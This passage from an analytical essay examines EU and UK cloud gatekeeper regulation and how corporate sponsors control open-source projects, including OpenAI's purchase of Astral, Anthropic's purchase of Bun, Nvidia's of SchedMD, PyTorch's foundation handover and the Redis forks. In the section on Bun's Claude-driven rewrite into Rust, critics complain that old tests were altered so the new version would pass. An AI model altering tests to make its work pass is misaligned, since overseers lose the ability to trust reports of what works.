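ICLE calls this order "backward" because the Commission chose the gatekeepers before it knew whether the obligations suited them. The complaint has some merit, since complying costs money even if it helps nobody. But once AWS and Azure have to report to the Commission, it will learn more about how customers leave them than it could have from outside, and the duties on contract terms and customer data are already useful.

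ICLE's stronger point, which Amazon also made, is that a company renting out servers does not stand between businesses and their customers. ICLE adds that if every essential supplier counts as a gateway, the word means little more than "big". Yet the Act lists cloud computing among the services it covers, so lawmakers must have thought that some cloud provider could qualify. ICLE accepts this and asks for better evidence that AWS and Azure do.

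Amazon plans to appeal, so the courts will decide. The EU's General Court upheld the designation of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, but annulled that of Facebook Marketplace because it found the Commission's treatment of a change in the facts "vague and hypothetical". Both cases began with the numerical thresholds, so judges have yet to say how much proof the other route requires. ICLE also thinks that the omission of Google, which Microsoft has criticised, leaves the decisions open to a claim of unequal treatment. The duties apply during an appeal unless the court suspends them, so customers should see some changes in 2027 whatever the outcome.

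Open Markets Institute Europe's *OMI Applauds EU Decision To Appoint Amazon and Microsoft As Cloud Gatekeepers*, by contrast, urges the Commission to open cases quickly if the companies resist and to finish the third investigation. It expects the decision to end unfair practices in the cloud market, which is too optimistic while the Act can do so little about licence prices and spending commitments.

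### Britain and the United States

Britain collected more evidence than the EU and chose a lighter remedy. In July 2025 the CMA's inquiry group recommended that the regulator consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would allow it to set binding rules for them. In March 2026 the CMA's board instead accepted the companies' voluntary commitments on transfer fees and interoperability. These commitments also extend the EU Data Act's switching standards to British customers. But the CMA cannot enforce them itself, according to ICLE. It planned only to review progress after six months.

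It was tougher on Microsoft's licences, and opened a strategic market status investigation into the company's business software. The worked example suggests this was a reasonable target. A company can plan for the cost of a move and recover it over time, but the extra charge for SQL Server recurs every year and reduces the saving meant to pay for the move.

The voluntary part is harder to defend. *The UK cannot afford a box-ticking solution to cloud dominance*, an opinion article in Computer Weekly, argues that large technology companies often find ways around regulators' instructions and calls for enforceable commitments. ICLE considers the board's decision proportionate because the market is changing fast and broad rules could discourage investment. The companies do have a reason to keep their word, because the board may still open a cloud investigation. The NHS will have to rely on that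 incentive when it replaces Palantir, since its hospitals cannot use the EU's rules.

American customers have fewer protections, because there is no federal counterpart to the Data Act and the utility-style rules that Ramzanali drafted for Congress remain a proposal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked the public about cloud companies' practices in 2023 and later published its study of their partnerships with AI developers. ICLE accepts that the study raises questions about spending commitments, but says it contains no evidence that a few firms are about to take over the market permanently. Bloomberg reported in November 2024 that the FTC had opened a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft that included its cloud licences. These actions gave customers no new right to leave, but customers did get the fee exemptions of 2024, which Hogg and Bulla attribute partly to pressure from the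 FTC.

### Whether customers need to switch at all

The main disagreement in these cases is whether low switching is harmful. ICLE argues that customers choose a provider for each new project, so a provider that raised its prices or let its service decline would lose future work even if its existing customers stayed. It cites a survey of 753 cloud decision-makers by the software company Flexera, in which 83% ran work on AWS and 79% on Azure, so at least 62% used both. The CMA and Ofcom also found strong competition for new customers.

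This argument is stronger when the market is growing quickly. If spending rises by 30% in a year, nearly a quarter of the new total is new business that providers have to compete for. If growth slowed to 5%, less than a twentieth would be new business, and providers would have much less to lose by treating existing customers badly.

It also assumes that old customers get the terms that new ones are offered. Large customers negotiate their prices privately, so a provider can give a start-up generous credits while conceding little to a hospital whose contract is up for renewal. Economists call this pattern "bargains-then-ripoffs", and ICLE points out that the early bargains may make up for the later prices. That may be true for a customer who understood the deal from the start, but it is less true for a hospital whose needs grew in ways nobody foresaw. The pattern is also hard on smaller providers,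 which can't afford to offer years of bargains while they wait for the profits.

Meyers and Bourreau, who looked specifically at AI computing, regard lock-in as a possible future harm and want regulators to intervene only against specific problems backed by good evidence. Microsoft's licences clearly meet that standard. Spending commitments probably do too, because a regulator could require discounts that reward each extra purchase without penalising a customer for moving one project. Transfer fees for customers who leave entirely hardly meet it now, since the largest providers have dropped them.

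### How to tell whether the rules work

The number of customers who switch can be a misleading measure of how easily they could leave. A hospital that could leave easily might use the threat to get a better price and then stay, so the switching statistics would show no change. Ofcom was concerned that some customers lack this bargaining power, writing that they cannot "credibly threaten to switch away".

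A better measure is the gap between what long-standing customers pay at renewal and what new customers of similar size pay for the same services. If leaving becomes easier, providers will have to offer old customers better terms, and the gap should narrow. If it has not narrowed two or three years after June 2027, the rules have probably changed little for the customers they were meant to help. The Commission and the CMA can both demand contracts from the companies, but they would need to collect the first set soon, because prices agreed after the rules take effect cannot serve as a baseline.

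Regulators could also measure the cost of switching directly. They could pay engineers to move one ordinary application, such as GeekRadar's photograph shop, from AWS to Azure and back every year, and count the hours until a newly uploaded picture appeared on the site. In the example of the software company, cutting the work from 60 engineer-months to 40 would save twelve times as much as abolishing the transfer fee. Some of any improvement would come from better coding tools rather than the law. Google's cloud would be a useful comparison because the Data Act applies to it but the Digital Markets Act does not. If moving the same application out of Google's cloud became easier as quickly as moving it between AWS and Azure, the gatekeeper rules would deserve little of the credit.

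## How a corporate sponsor gains control of an open-source project

Customers who build on open-source programs such as Spark can change cloud providers more easily, but they still depend on whoever develops those programs. A company can take over that role without changing the licence, because the licence does not determine who writes the next version, who approves it, or who runs the download site. A sponsor (a company that pays for a project's development) can acquire these powers one at a time, or get most of them at once by buying the firm behind the project.

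### Paying the people who write the code

A company that employs a project's maintainers effectively chooses which changes go into the project. *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-Hosted Open Source Software Projects* (Osborne, Ye and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the work on three AI projects came from the companies that owned them. The projects were Google's TensorFlow, its rival PyTorch from Meta, and Transformers, a tool from the start-up Hugging Face for downloading and adapting ready-made models. The researchers collected every recorded change, or commit, up to September 2022, when Meta gave PyTorch to a foundation. They removed commits by bots, set aside people with fewer than five commits, and identified the remaining contributors' employers from email addresses, profiles and web searches.

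| Project | Owner at the time | Owner's share of commits | Owner's share of lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Meta | 84% | 84% |
| TensorFlow | Google | 85% | 34% |
| Transformers | Hugging Face | 91% | 94% |

A company can control an open-source project without writing most of its code. Companies other than Google, including Nvidia, Intel and IBM, wrote about two-thirds of TensorFlow's lines, perhaps in a few very large contributions. But Google employed the maintainers, so the other companies needed its staff to accept their work. A company could also gain most of a project's expertise by hiring a small group of contributors. In Transformers, for example, fewer than 8% of contributors made 80% of the commits.

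A company that controls a project's staff also gains control of its roadmap, the plan of what to build next. A contributor from another company told Osborne and colleagues about regular private meetings at which selected companies and PyTorch's maintainers compared their upcoming releases and priorities. Both the contributor's employer and Meta wanted PyTorch to run well on the employer's chips. The meetings were private for a fair reason, to protect trade secrets, but this meant that a university laboratory or a hospital learned of the decisions afterwards. The account comes from one of only ten interviews, which the researchers obtained by sending 350 invitations.

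### Names, downloads, hosting and contributors' rights

Meta, Google and Hugging Face each owned the trademark on its project's name. An open-source licence lets anyone copy the code, but because of the trademark a fork normally needs a new name, which is why the programmers who left OpenOffice called their version LibreOffice. People who search for the old name will find the sponsor's version first.

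Release channels, where users get finished versions of software, matter because few people turn source code into a working program themselves. In 2020 Red Hat, which sells support for the Linux operating system, announced that it would end CentOS, its free edition of Linux. The Institute for Research Software notes that the announcement came two years after IBM bought Red Hat. The code remained open, but people who relied on the free edition had to find another supplier or pay. Anaconda's new terms for its download repository had the same effect.

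Some sponsors ask outside programmers to sign a contributor licence agreement, which gives the company extra rights over the code they contribute. Google required one for TensorFlow and Meta required one for PyTorch, but Hugging Face did not require one for its project. How much power the agreement adds depends on the project's licence. All three projects use permissive licences, which already let anyone build a closed product from the code. The GNU General Public License (GPL) requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code, so a company normally cannot sell a closed version unless it holds rights to every part. A sponsor that has collected those rights can release future versions under new terms, while everyone else must follow the GPL.

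Somebody also has to pay for the servers that hold a project's code. The developers of Python, the language used for most AI software, keep its source code on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. In *Thoughts on OpenAI acquiring Astral and uv/ruff/ty*, a discussion on the Python developers' forum in March 2026, one participant described GitHub as a useful monopoly with corporate interests of its own. Another replied that Python's developers had considered alternatives before moving there, and that they could leave fairly easily because GitHub is built around git, an open-source program. The code would be easy to move, since a full copy made with git includes the project's history, but bug reports, discussions and automatic tests would take much longer.

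### Board seats and the reasons for donating

A company can also donate a project to a foundation, giving up sole control but keeping some influence through a seat on the foundation's board. When the PyTorch Foundation started in 2022, its governing board had representatives from AMD, Amazon, Google, Hugging Face, IBM, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Osborne (2024), in *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence*, explains that board members vote on PyTorch's strategic direction and see new features early, while the maintainers keep control of technical decisions. No company could outvote the other eight, but the universities and hospitals that used PyTorch had no vote because all nine members were technology companies.

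A foundation does not guarantee that power is spread out. About 10% of the companies contributing to OpenStack, a cloud computing platform, make 80% of the commits. IBM continued to dominate the Eclipse Foundation's programming-tool projects long after setting up the foundation.

Osborne studied why companies donate AI software to the Linux Foundation by examining 43 donations made between 2018 and 2022. Osborne read the companies' pitches and announcements, surveyed the projects' maintainers, and interviewed ten maintainers and two foundation employees. Maintainers of 16 projects answered the survey. All 16 said attracting new contributors was important to their company. Fourteen wanted more people to use the software, 13 wanted open governance, 12 hoped to improve the company's reputation and 10 wanted to influence industry standards.

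Open governance helps with the other aims because companies are reluctant to work on a project that a competitor controls. A chip maker might spend a year adapting its products to PyTorch and then have the owner change the terms, a risk economists call hold-up. One interviewee described the donation as a trade in which the company gives up full control and expects a community to help it reach its goals.

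Customers and employees sometimes push for a donation as well. Clients of the consultancy that made Kedro, a tool for organising data analysis, asked what would happen if its team disappeared. The creator of Ludwig, a tool for building AI models, donated it so that it would survive a reorganisation and the creator's departure. In the survey, developers drove the decision to donate in six cases and managers in seven.

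Osborne discloses having worked for the Linux Foundation as a research contractor, and maintainers who were pleased with their donation may have been readier to reply. The survey is therefore better evidence of which motives exist than of how common they are. It also includes nobody from PyTorch, the largest donation. Several maintainers of other projects guessed that Meta wanted to finish off TensorFlow, and one called the donation "a death knell". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told shareholders that Meta made PyTorch open in the first place because researchers elsewhere use it, which makes it easy for Meta to adopt what they invent.

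On this evidence, donating a project appeals most to a company that needs outsiders' help or trust. A company that can do all the work itself has less reason to share control. Donating may not bring more help, though, since a study of PyTorch found no overall increase in activity after it was donated.

### OpenAI and Astral

On 19 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would buy Astral, a start-up whose three free tools many Python programmers used every day. uv downloads the packages of ready-made code that a program needs and keeps each project's packages separate, so a hospital analyst can run a five-year-old script without breaking a new one. Ruff flags likely mistakes in code and tidies its layout. ty checks that each part of a program receives the kind of data it expects, such as a date. Astral's founder, Charlie Marsh, said the tools together were downloaded hundreds of millions of times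 a month.

OpenAI wanted Astral's tools for Codex, its AI system for writing software. Codex has to install packages, test its own code and repair errors, and the tools help with all three. OpenAI (2026) reported that more than 2 million people used Codex each week, three times as many as at the start of the year. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Astral also runs a package-hosting service that can supply ready-configured copies of PyTorch. Neither company announced a price.

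OpenAI said that it planned to support the open-source tools after the deal closed and would explore ways for them to work more closely with Codex. Marsh promised to "keep building in the open." But neither company said how long the support would last, offered outsiders a vote on the roadmap or proposed moving the tools to a foundation.

Some forum participants objected to OpenAI itself and offered to help pay for a fork. One thought OpenAI's work with the US Department of Defense might be a problem for European users. Others worried about Python's dependence on companies that anyone with enough money can buy. One recalled that programmers had come to treat uv as the solution to Python's packaging problems, and that the maintainer of an alternative had considered retiring his own tool, Hatch. Others saw no cause for alarm yet, because Astral had earned their trust. One said the deal could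 even be good for uv, as long as OpenAI did not insist on building an AI assistant into it.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, expected OpenAI to look after the projects well. But he noted that OpenAI had little record of maintaining open-source software it had bought, although it had just acquired Promptfoo and hired the creator of OpenClaw, which was moving to a foundation. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a deal to buy another company, Pierre, whose open-source libraries for browsing files and reviewing changes were already part of the Codex app.

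Astral's tools have continued to develop since March. On 23 July, Westbrook (2026) announced in *Ruff v0.16.0* that Ruff would apply 413 of its 968 rules by default, up from 59. This looks like a sensible improvement, because the old selection had missed some serious errors, and users can restore that selection with two lines of settings. The change also shows how much a maintainer can do without changing a licence, since programmers who upgraded could find hundreds of new warnings in code that had passed the day before. Five days later, Astral published a new version of uv on its usual GitHub page (*Release 0.12.0*, 2026).

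These releases are weak evidence of how OpenAI will behave, because it may not yet have been in charge. The deal needed regulatory approval, and the two companies were to remain separate until it closed. On 25 October Astral's home page, *High-performance Python tooling*, still carried the message "Astral to join OpenAI". The page may have been out of date, but if the deal was still open then, users have not yet seen a release made under OpenAI's ownership.

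### Anthropic and Bun

Anthropic bought Bun on 2 December 2025 for an undisclosed price. It was Anthropic's first acquisition, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic makes first acquisition with purchase of Bun to accelerate Claude Code* (2025). Bun runs, builds and tests programs written in JavaScript, the main programming language of websites. Anthropic distributes Claude Code, its AI system for writing software, as a Bun program.

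When Anthropic bought Bun, it promised that the project would stay open source under the permissive MIT licence. Bun's announcement gave a commercial reason to believe this: "If Bun breaks, Claude Code breaks." Bun had no revenue but enough money to last more than four years, so the purchase was not a rescue. Its founder, Jarred Sumner, explained that investors eventually need a return, and that joining Anthropic meant users would not have to go through the company's search for a way to make money.

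Anthropic influenced Bun before acquiring it. Bun's team had prioritized the Claude Code team's requests for several months, and a bot running Claude Code had more changes accepted into Bun's code than any other account. A large user that files good bug reports and supplies useful tools can strongly influence a project without paying for it.

Since then, Bun's users have seen how control of a roadmap works in practice. In the spring of 2026, Sumner had Claude translate all 535,496 lines of Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. When worried users found the experiment, Sumner replied on 5 May that there was a "very high chance" of throwing the code away. Nine days later, Sumner made the Rust code the main version, according to heise online's *AI Porting*.

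*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives the technical case for the rewrite. Many of Bun's crashes came from memory-handling mistakes, most of which Rust detects before a program runs. About 64 copies of a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released worked on the rewrite in parallel for 11 days. The work would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year to do it by hand. Critics quoted by heise online complained that the team had altered some old tests so that the new version would pass. Sumner replied that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, which does not fully address the complaint about altered ones.

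As Bun's founder, Sumner could have ordered a rewrite anyway, and he presents this one as a personal decision made to benefit users. But Anthropic, which owns Bun, supplied the unreleased model and probably the budget. Outside programmers who knew Bun's Zig code now have to learn roughly 780,000 lines of Rust, while Anthropic employs the people and owns the models that produced it. Users who preferred the old version could stay on it, but they would eventually stop getting security fixes.

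Anthropic also built the new version of Bun into Claude Code from 17 June, about two months before the finished public release, *Bun 1.4* (2026), on 20 August. Willison (2026) confirmed the early use in July by finding the number of an unreleased Bun version inside a copy of Claude Code. The order probably helped other users, because millions of Claude Code users tested the software before it reached them. A preview version was already available to anyone, so Bun was not holding back the improvements to give Claude Code an advantage, which would have been a problem. Bun 1.4 also passes 1,517 more compatibility tests for Node.js, the established program it is meant to replace, which mainly helps people who may have no dealings with Anthropic. Monthly downloads have roughly tripled since the purchase.

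### Nvidia and Slurm

Nvidia's purchase of SchedMD on 15 December 2025 involves a sharper conflict of interest. SchedMD is the main developer of Slurm, an open-source program that decides when and where jobs run in a large group of computers. Universities use it to allocate time on their supercomputers, and AI developers use it to train models. Nvidia reported that more than half of the world's 100 fastest supercomputers run Slurm. Slurm's developers founded SchedMD in 2010 and sell support to several hundred customers, including government agencies, banks and healthcare organisations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia acquires Slurm developer SchedMD to enhance its software capabilities* (2025). Nvidia did not disclose the price.

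Nvidia promised to keep Slurm open source and "vendor-neutral", meaning that Slurm will also support rival chips. Anthropic and OpenAI want Bun and uv to work well for everybody, since they lose little by it and their own products benefit. But Nvidia earns its money from the chips that Slurm manages. Slow support for a new AMD chip would steer buyers towards Nvidia, as slow support in PyTorch can, and Nvidia could attribute the delay to a busy team.

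Slurm has better legal protection than Bun because it is licensed under the GPL, as The Stack's *NVIDIA schlurps Slurm, snaffles SchedMD* confirms. Nvidia would need the agreement of everyone who holds rights in Slurm's code before it could sell a closed version. The GPL would not stop Nvidia from delaying support for AMD's chips, however. The best test of Nvidia's promise would be to compare the dates on which Slurm supports each company's new products, and AMD has good reason to record them.

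### Could users fork uv?

The usual reply to these worries is that anyone can fork the code. Willison quoted a reassurance from Astral's side that the worst case was "fork and move on". One participant in the Python forum thread doubted that a fork could find enough programmers who care about Python packaging, know Rust and do not work for Astral. Another answered that there must be hundreds, perhaps a thousand.

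A third participant counted uv's possible long-term maintainers. GitHub listed 536 contributors, but many had made a single change or had not written any Rust. Only 57 accounts had made at least five commits, the participant's minimum. Excluding two bots, Claude and nine people who publicly listed themselves as members of Astral left 45.

The figure of 45 is generous in some ways, because five commits can be five corrections to the manual and the count would still include Astral staff who keep their membership private. It also doesn't measure willingness to maintain the project, and most of the 45 presumably have jobs. One sceptic in the thread guessed that there would be fewer than five likely maintainers. Osborne and colleagues also treated five commits as the minimum that made someone worth studying, which suggests that the bar is low.

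In other ways the count is too strict, because it leaves out skilled Rust programmers who never had a reason to contribute while Astral was doing the work well. A company that relied on uv could hire some of them, and five paid engineers would get more done than 45 people working in their spare time. Defenders of forking cited OpenTofu, which started in 2023 after HashiCorp put a more restrictive licence on Terraform, its tool for setting up cloud services. Companies paid for much of the work on OpenTofu, so the example supports the argument only if some company would also pay for work on a fork of uv.

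The number of people a fork needs also depends on what its users want. One participant wanted only security fixes and had managed for months on an old version. A few volunteers could probably provide security fixes for uv for a while. Keeping up with Astral's own team would be much harder, and if the fork fell behind, most users would have little reason to move to it.

Another participant argued that if forking were a real option, OpenAI would have forked uv instead of buying Astral. This is a good argument about what OpenAI was paying for. It could already use all of uv's code for free, so it must have wanted things the licence does not cover, such as the engineers, the name, the hosting service and the power to decide what comes next. A fork would have to replace all of these. But that doesn't mean a fork would fail, because users who only want to keep uv working need much less than OpenAI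 does.

AI tools may reduce the number of people needed to maintain a fork. If Claude could translate half a million lines of Bun in 11 days, a small group could give a model much of the routine work on a fork of uv. Its members would still have to check the results and persuade others to trust them, and they might also end up paying OpenAI or Anthropic for the model.

uv's users have a way out that does not need a fork, since they could return to pip, Python's older installer. One participant pointed out that Python now has a standard format for recording which packages a project uses, which makes going back easier. The analyst in the hospital would wait longer for installations and otherwise notice little. That option lasts only while somebody keeps working on the alternatives, which is why one participant was so pleased that Hatch's maintainer had not retired it.

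## What happens when control changes hands or a sponsor leaves

OpenAI's purchase of Astral is too recent to show whether users gain or lose when a project changes hands. Researchers know more about two older cases, because the full history of who wrote the code is public. In 2022 Meta gave up sole control of PyTorch but kept paying for most of the work. In 2020 Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox web browser, laid off much of the team that worked on the Rust programming language.

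### PyTorch after Meta gave up sole control

Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, studied PyTorch because its control rights changed while its licence stayed the same. In September 2022, Meta gave up the power to set the project's strategy alone, and the board of a new foundation took over that role. Anyone could use and alter the code before and after the change. The board began with six companies, according to the Linux Foundation (2022), and Hugging Face, IBM and Intel joined during 2023.

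Yue and Nagle collected every contribution to PyTorch from April 2020 to September 2023 and worked out contributors' employers from email addresses and profiles. Of the 4,138 contributors, about a third worked for Meta, and they made more than 70% of the commits. Another 569 worked for other companies, and 265 of those were at chip makers. (Google counts as a chip maker here because nearly all its work on PyTorch was to make the software run on its own TPUs.)

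Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much one group changed with how much another group changed over the same period. If a boom in AI had made everyone more active, both groups would have risen and the comparison would cancel out the boom. Yue and Nagle first compared company employees with people who had no known company, such as students and hobbyists. They treated April to September 2022 separately, because Meta was then discussing the handover privately with a few companies. These are the chances that a contributor was active in any given month, calculated from their estimates:

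| Contributors | Before | During the handover | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 12.1% | 15.8% | 12.4% |
| Other companies | 11.2% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| – chip makers | 9.9% | 18.0% | 20.2% |
| – app developers and cloud providers | 12.0% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
| No known company | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.4% |

The rate for other companies rose by 3.9 percentage points and the rate for people with no known company rose by 0.8, a difference of 3.1 points. Yue and Nagle describe the companies' rise as about 25%, but they divide it by the later figure, and it is about 35% of the starting level. The result is also uncertain because the estimate for the year after the handover is not statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly have produced it.

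The difference between types of company is much clearer. Chip makers' employees became twice as likely to contribute, while employees of app developers and cloud providers became slightly less likely to. The 11.5-point gap is too large to be due to chance.

Meta's employees were most active during the handover, then returned to roughly their earlier level. Several of Meta's senior contributors made their last commits just before the announcement. Yue and Nagle do not claim that the handover caused this decline, since Meta may have given up control because it already planned to spend less. But Meta did most of the work, so the drop from its peak offset most of the outsiders' gain, and total activity barely rose.

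Yue and Nagle divided PyTorch's code into 158 areas and found that where Meta did less, other companies tended to do less too, rather than replace its work. A chip maker's work elsewhere in PyTorch would not have helped a hospital that relied on one of those areas.

### Why chip makers responded

Yue and Nagle explain the pattern as a hold-up problem. A chip maker benefits from its work on PyTorch only while the project keeps supporting its chips, and before 2022 Meta could have dropped that support without asking anyone. A firm that uses PyTorch to read hospital scans has much less to fear, because it relies on commands that all users share and can keep using an old copy of the software. Chip makers responded most to the handover, as expected if fear of Meta had been holding companies back.

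Nvidia fits this explanation too. It was the only chip maker that contributed less afterwards, and its chips were already so popular that Meta could hardly have stopped supporting them. Having a vote does not seem to have mattered much. Amazon and Microsoft joined the board and contributed no more than before, while the rise in contributions came from the chip makers that were not founding members. For those companies, it was presumably enough that Meta could no longer decide alone.

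The release of ChatGPT two months after the handover could also explain this result. It set off a rush for AI chips, which gave chip makers a new reason to improve AI software whoever controlled it. Yue and Nagle therefore made the same comparison for TensorFlow, which Google still controlled. Chip makers and other companies both became less active there, at about the same pace. Subtracting TensorFlow's result from PyTorch's still leaves a gap of 9.8 points.

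This is stronger evidence against a general rush into AI software than against a rush into PyTorch in particular. PyTorch was already more popular than TensorFlow among researchers, and a chip maker reacting to ChatGPT would probably have invested in the program its customers preferred. Yue and Nagle reply that very few people moved from one project to the other, but a company can move its budget without moving people, by assigning different engineers to the second project.

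Chip makers had become more active by the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released, which supports Yue and Nagle's argument that ChatGPT does not explain the increase. The timing is also puzzling, because companies that did not know about Meta's private talks could not have been responding to them. Yue and Nagle have no record of which companies Meta approached.

The paper acknowledges other limits. PyTorch is one project, and the handover affected all its contributors on the same day, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Meta also kept more day-to-day power than the announcement implied. As late as July 2024, only its employees could complete the last step of accepting a change, because Meta runs its own products on the same code. Finally, Nagle's laboratory receives money from the Linux Foundation and GitHub. The paper states that neither had a role in the study, and its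 finding that a handover to the Linux Foundation brought almost no extra work overall is not one a sponsor would have hoped for.

### Mozilla's exit from Rust

Meta stayed on as a contributor and board member, so PyTorch shows little about what happens when a sponsor leaves. Rust is a better case. A Mozilla employee began the language as a personal project in 2006, and the company paid for a team from 2009. On 11 August 2020, with its revenue under pressure, Mozilla laid off many of the people working on Rust. Astral later wrote uv in the language, and Bun moved to it in 2026.

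Németh and Wachs (2025), in *Anchor Sponsor Firms in Open Source Software Ecosystems*, call Mozilla an anchor sponsor, after the large shop that draws customers to a shopping centre. They counted weekly activity on 24,245 Rust libraries from January 2019 to February 2021, then projected the trend from before Mozilla's layoffs and compared it with actual activity.

Commits immediately fell by 9%. Weekly growth also slowed from about 0.9% to 0.3%, so after 20 weeks commits were roughly a fifth below the old trend. Losing Mozilla's own staff could not explain the decline, because they had made only 1.1% of the commits in the first half of 2020. Even if all of them had stopped, the initial drop would have been about an eighth as large.

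Most of the damage to Rust came from a drop in newcomers. After 20 weeks, the numbers of new developers and new projects were both more than 20% below trend, but existing developers were not leaving noticeably faster. Former Mozilla developers' activity fell by about half, then recovered within those 20 weeks. Németh and Wachs conclude that Mozilla's backing had reassured newcomers that Rust would last. People who already knew the language well needed that reassurance less.

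The estimated effect depends heavily on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. Growth of 0.9% a week comes to about 60% a year, which few projects can keep up for long, and the early pandemic may have changed how much spare time programmers had. Németh and Wachs have no comparison group to correct for either problem.

They also report that developers with no close ties to Mozilla's staff fell furthest below trend. That result is weaker than it looks, because the groups include only people who had contributed before the layoffs. Each group could gain members until August 2020 and only lose them afterwards, so some of the slowdown was inevitable. The counts of new developers and new projects do not have this problem.

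Rust found other sponsors. In February 2021 Amazon, Google, Huawei, Microsoft and Mozilla announced the Rust Foundation, which manages the language's trademarks and domain names. Németh and Wachs point out that Rust was in wide use by late 2020, and that other employers could hire many of the people Mozilla had let go. They cannot tell how Rust would have fared if Mozilla had left in 2017. A project like uv, which has many users but few experienced developers outside its owner, would probably be more vulnerable to losing its sponsor than Rust was.

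### When the sponsor changes the licence

A sponsor can also stay and change the terms, as HashiCorp did with Terraform on 10 August 2023, according to Scalr's *Announcing OpenTF*. The new licence, the Business Source License, lets people read the code but restricts some commercial uses. heise's *Terraform competitor OpenTofu joins the CNCF in sandbox status* reports that companies adopt this licence to protect products such as hosted services. The change applied only to future versions, so Scalr and other companies that sold services around Terraform could copy the last open version. Their fork became OpenTofu.

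Redis, which websites use to keep data in a computer's working memory so they can fetch it quickly, also changed its licence in March 2024. The newsletter Normcore Tech attributes the change to the company's wish to stop Amazon and other large cloud providers from selling Redis as a service of their own. Elasticsearch, a search program, had changed its licence in 2021, and Amazon had responded with a fork called OpenSearch, according to The Stack's *battle of the redis forks begins*.

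Within a week of the Redis announcement, former contributors started a fork named Valkey at the Linux Foundation. The programmer Drew DeVault started another, Redict, which had no commercial backer. Redict (2024) chose a close relative of the GPL, so modified versions must stay open, and refused to use contributor licence agreements. Its founding statement mentions a promise a Redis co-founder made in 2018 about Redis's licence, and Redict presented its own licence as a much stronger guarantee. Users of uv, Bun and Slurm now rely on similar company promises.

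Terraform is still being developed more than two years after the licence change. HashiCorp now belongs to IBM, and *Terraform advances infrastructure lifecycle management for the agentic era* (Chen, 2026) announced new tools that let companies set rules for people and AI agents who use Terraform to change their systems. Other suppliers still build for it. In the same week, the backup company Cohesity said that HashiCorp had approved its recovery service for use with Terraform (Lagonsin, 2026, *Cohesity & IBM validate cloud recovery with Terraform*). OpenTofu continues as a free alternative.

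Redis went back to an open-source licence, perhaps partly because of Valkey's success, though the company had other reasons to want programmers' goodwill. Redict closed in November 2026. Linuxiac's *Redict Redis Fork Shuts Down as Valkey Gains Ground* (2026) reports that DeVault could not attract enough contributors once Valkey was thriving and Redis was open again. He advises Redict's users to move to Valkey rather than Redis, because Redis still has a contributor licence agreement that might allow another change of terms.

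By the project's own account, the number of proposed changes to Valkey roughly doubled in 2026, and the number of contributors nearly doubled (Pham 2026, *ValkeyConf 2026*). Much of the new code comes from AI tools, so the project's reviewers now have far more to check. Other AI tools and a wider group of people now do some of the reviewing.

Moving from one program to the other is still easy. A Redict user who installed it in the usual way replaces one package and moves a settings file, which is far less work than changing cloud provider. Switching may get harder, because Valkey is adding features, including a new way of storing data for AI models, and software that uses them will not run on Redis unless Redis copies them. *Accountability in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (Sharma, Bock and colleagues, 2025), a report on a workshop of 24 researchers and practitioners, notes that forks can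 do harm by dividing a community, but that some reunite after years apart, as GCC, a tool that turns source code into working programs, did with its fork EGCS. There is no sign that Redis and Valkey will reunite.

### Who pays for the forks

Valkey's founders included Madelyn Olson, an engineer at Amazon, and Ping Xie, an engineer at Google, according to the Linux Foundation. Both companies rent out databases like Redis and Valkey. When Redis tried to make cloud providers pay for its software, they paid their own engineers to continue the free version as Valkey. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, defends its support for Valkey by saying that people who have invested years in a project cannot just walk away. That is true of the contributors, but Amazon also avoided having to buy a licence from Redis.

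This has worked out well for users so far, because they get maintained software at no charge. But a fork backed by a cloud provider does little to reduce their dependence on that provider. Cloud.gov, a hosting platform run by the US government, is replacing Redis with Valkey, and Linuxiac's *US Government's Cloud.gov Drops Redis in Favor of Valkey* (2026) gives 15 January 2027 as the deadline for existing users. Those users run Redis through Amazon's ElastiCache service and will stay with Amazon after the switch.

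Start-ups may become less willing to release open code. If a company gives its code away, a cloud provider can sell it as a service, and if the company then restricts the licence, the provider can fork the code and probably outspend the company. Some founders will therefore keep their code closed from the start, and users will lose open versions that might otherwise have existed.

OpenTofu's backers are much smaller. Harness, Gruntwork, Spacelift, env0 and Scalr together promised 19 full-time developers for at least five years, according to heise. At an assumed cost of $200,000 each, that is $3.8 million a year, which a government could also afford. If one of the five companies dropped out, the project would lose perhaps four developers. A harder problem is that the companies sell similar services to similar customers, so they could easily all have a bad year at the same time.

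Each surviving fork was funded by companies that stood to lose business under the new licence. Redict had no such company behind it and closed after two and a half years. If OpenAI neglected uv or changed it to favour Codex, Google or Anthropic might well pay for a fork, because their own coding tools also need to install Python packages. A program for drawing up hospital rotas would have a much harder time finding a sponsor, because only a few users depend on it and those with money have little reason to fund it.

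### What a foundation can prevent

Foundations are good at stopping one company from taking a project back. Scalr's *How OpenTofu's Community-First Approach is Reshaping Infrastructure as Code* notes that the Linux Foundation holds OpenTofu's trademarks. A departing sponsor therefore could not take the name with it. HashiCorp owned Terraform's name and could change its licence, so people who disagreed had to start again under a new name. Valkey's permissive licence lets any company build a closed product from the code, but that company could not close Valkey itself.

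This protection slows decisions somewhat. Jacob Murphy, one of Valkey's maintainers, compares shared control to a computer system spread over several machines, which needs more coordination but keeps running when one of them fails. Valkey holds weekly committee meetings and has a faster procedure for small decisions.

A foundation cannot make sponsors stay. More than half of the companies that joined OpenStack in one version later withdrew, according to earlier research cited by Németh and Wachs. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, where OpenTofu now sits, had 231 projects in November 2026 (CNCF, 2026), and no foundation could hire enough engineers to replace departing sponsors across that many projects. A foundation can, however, give other companies a reason to be involved before a sponsor leaves. The Rust Foundation started six months after Mozilla's layoffs, and an earlier start might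 have reassured some of the newcomers who stayed away.

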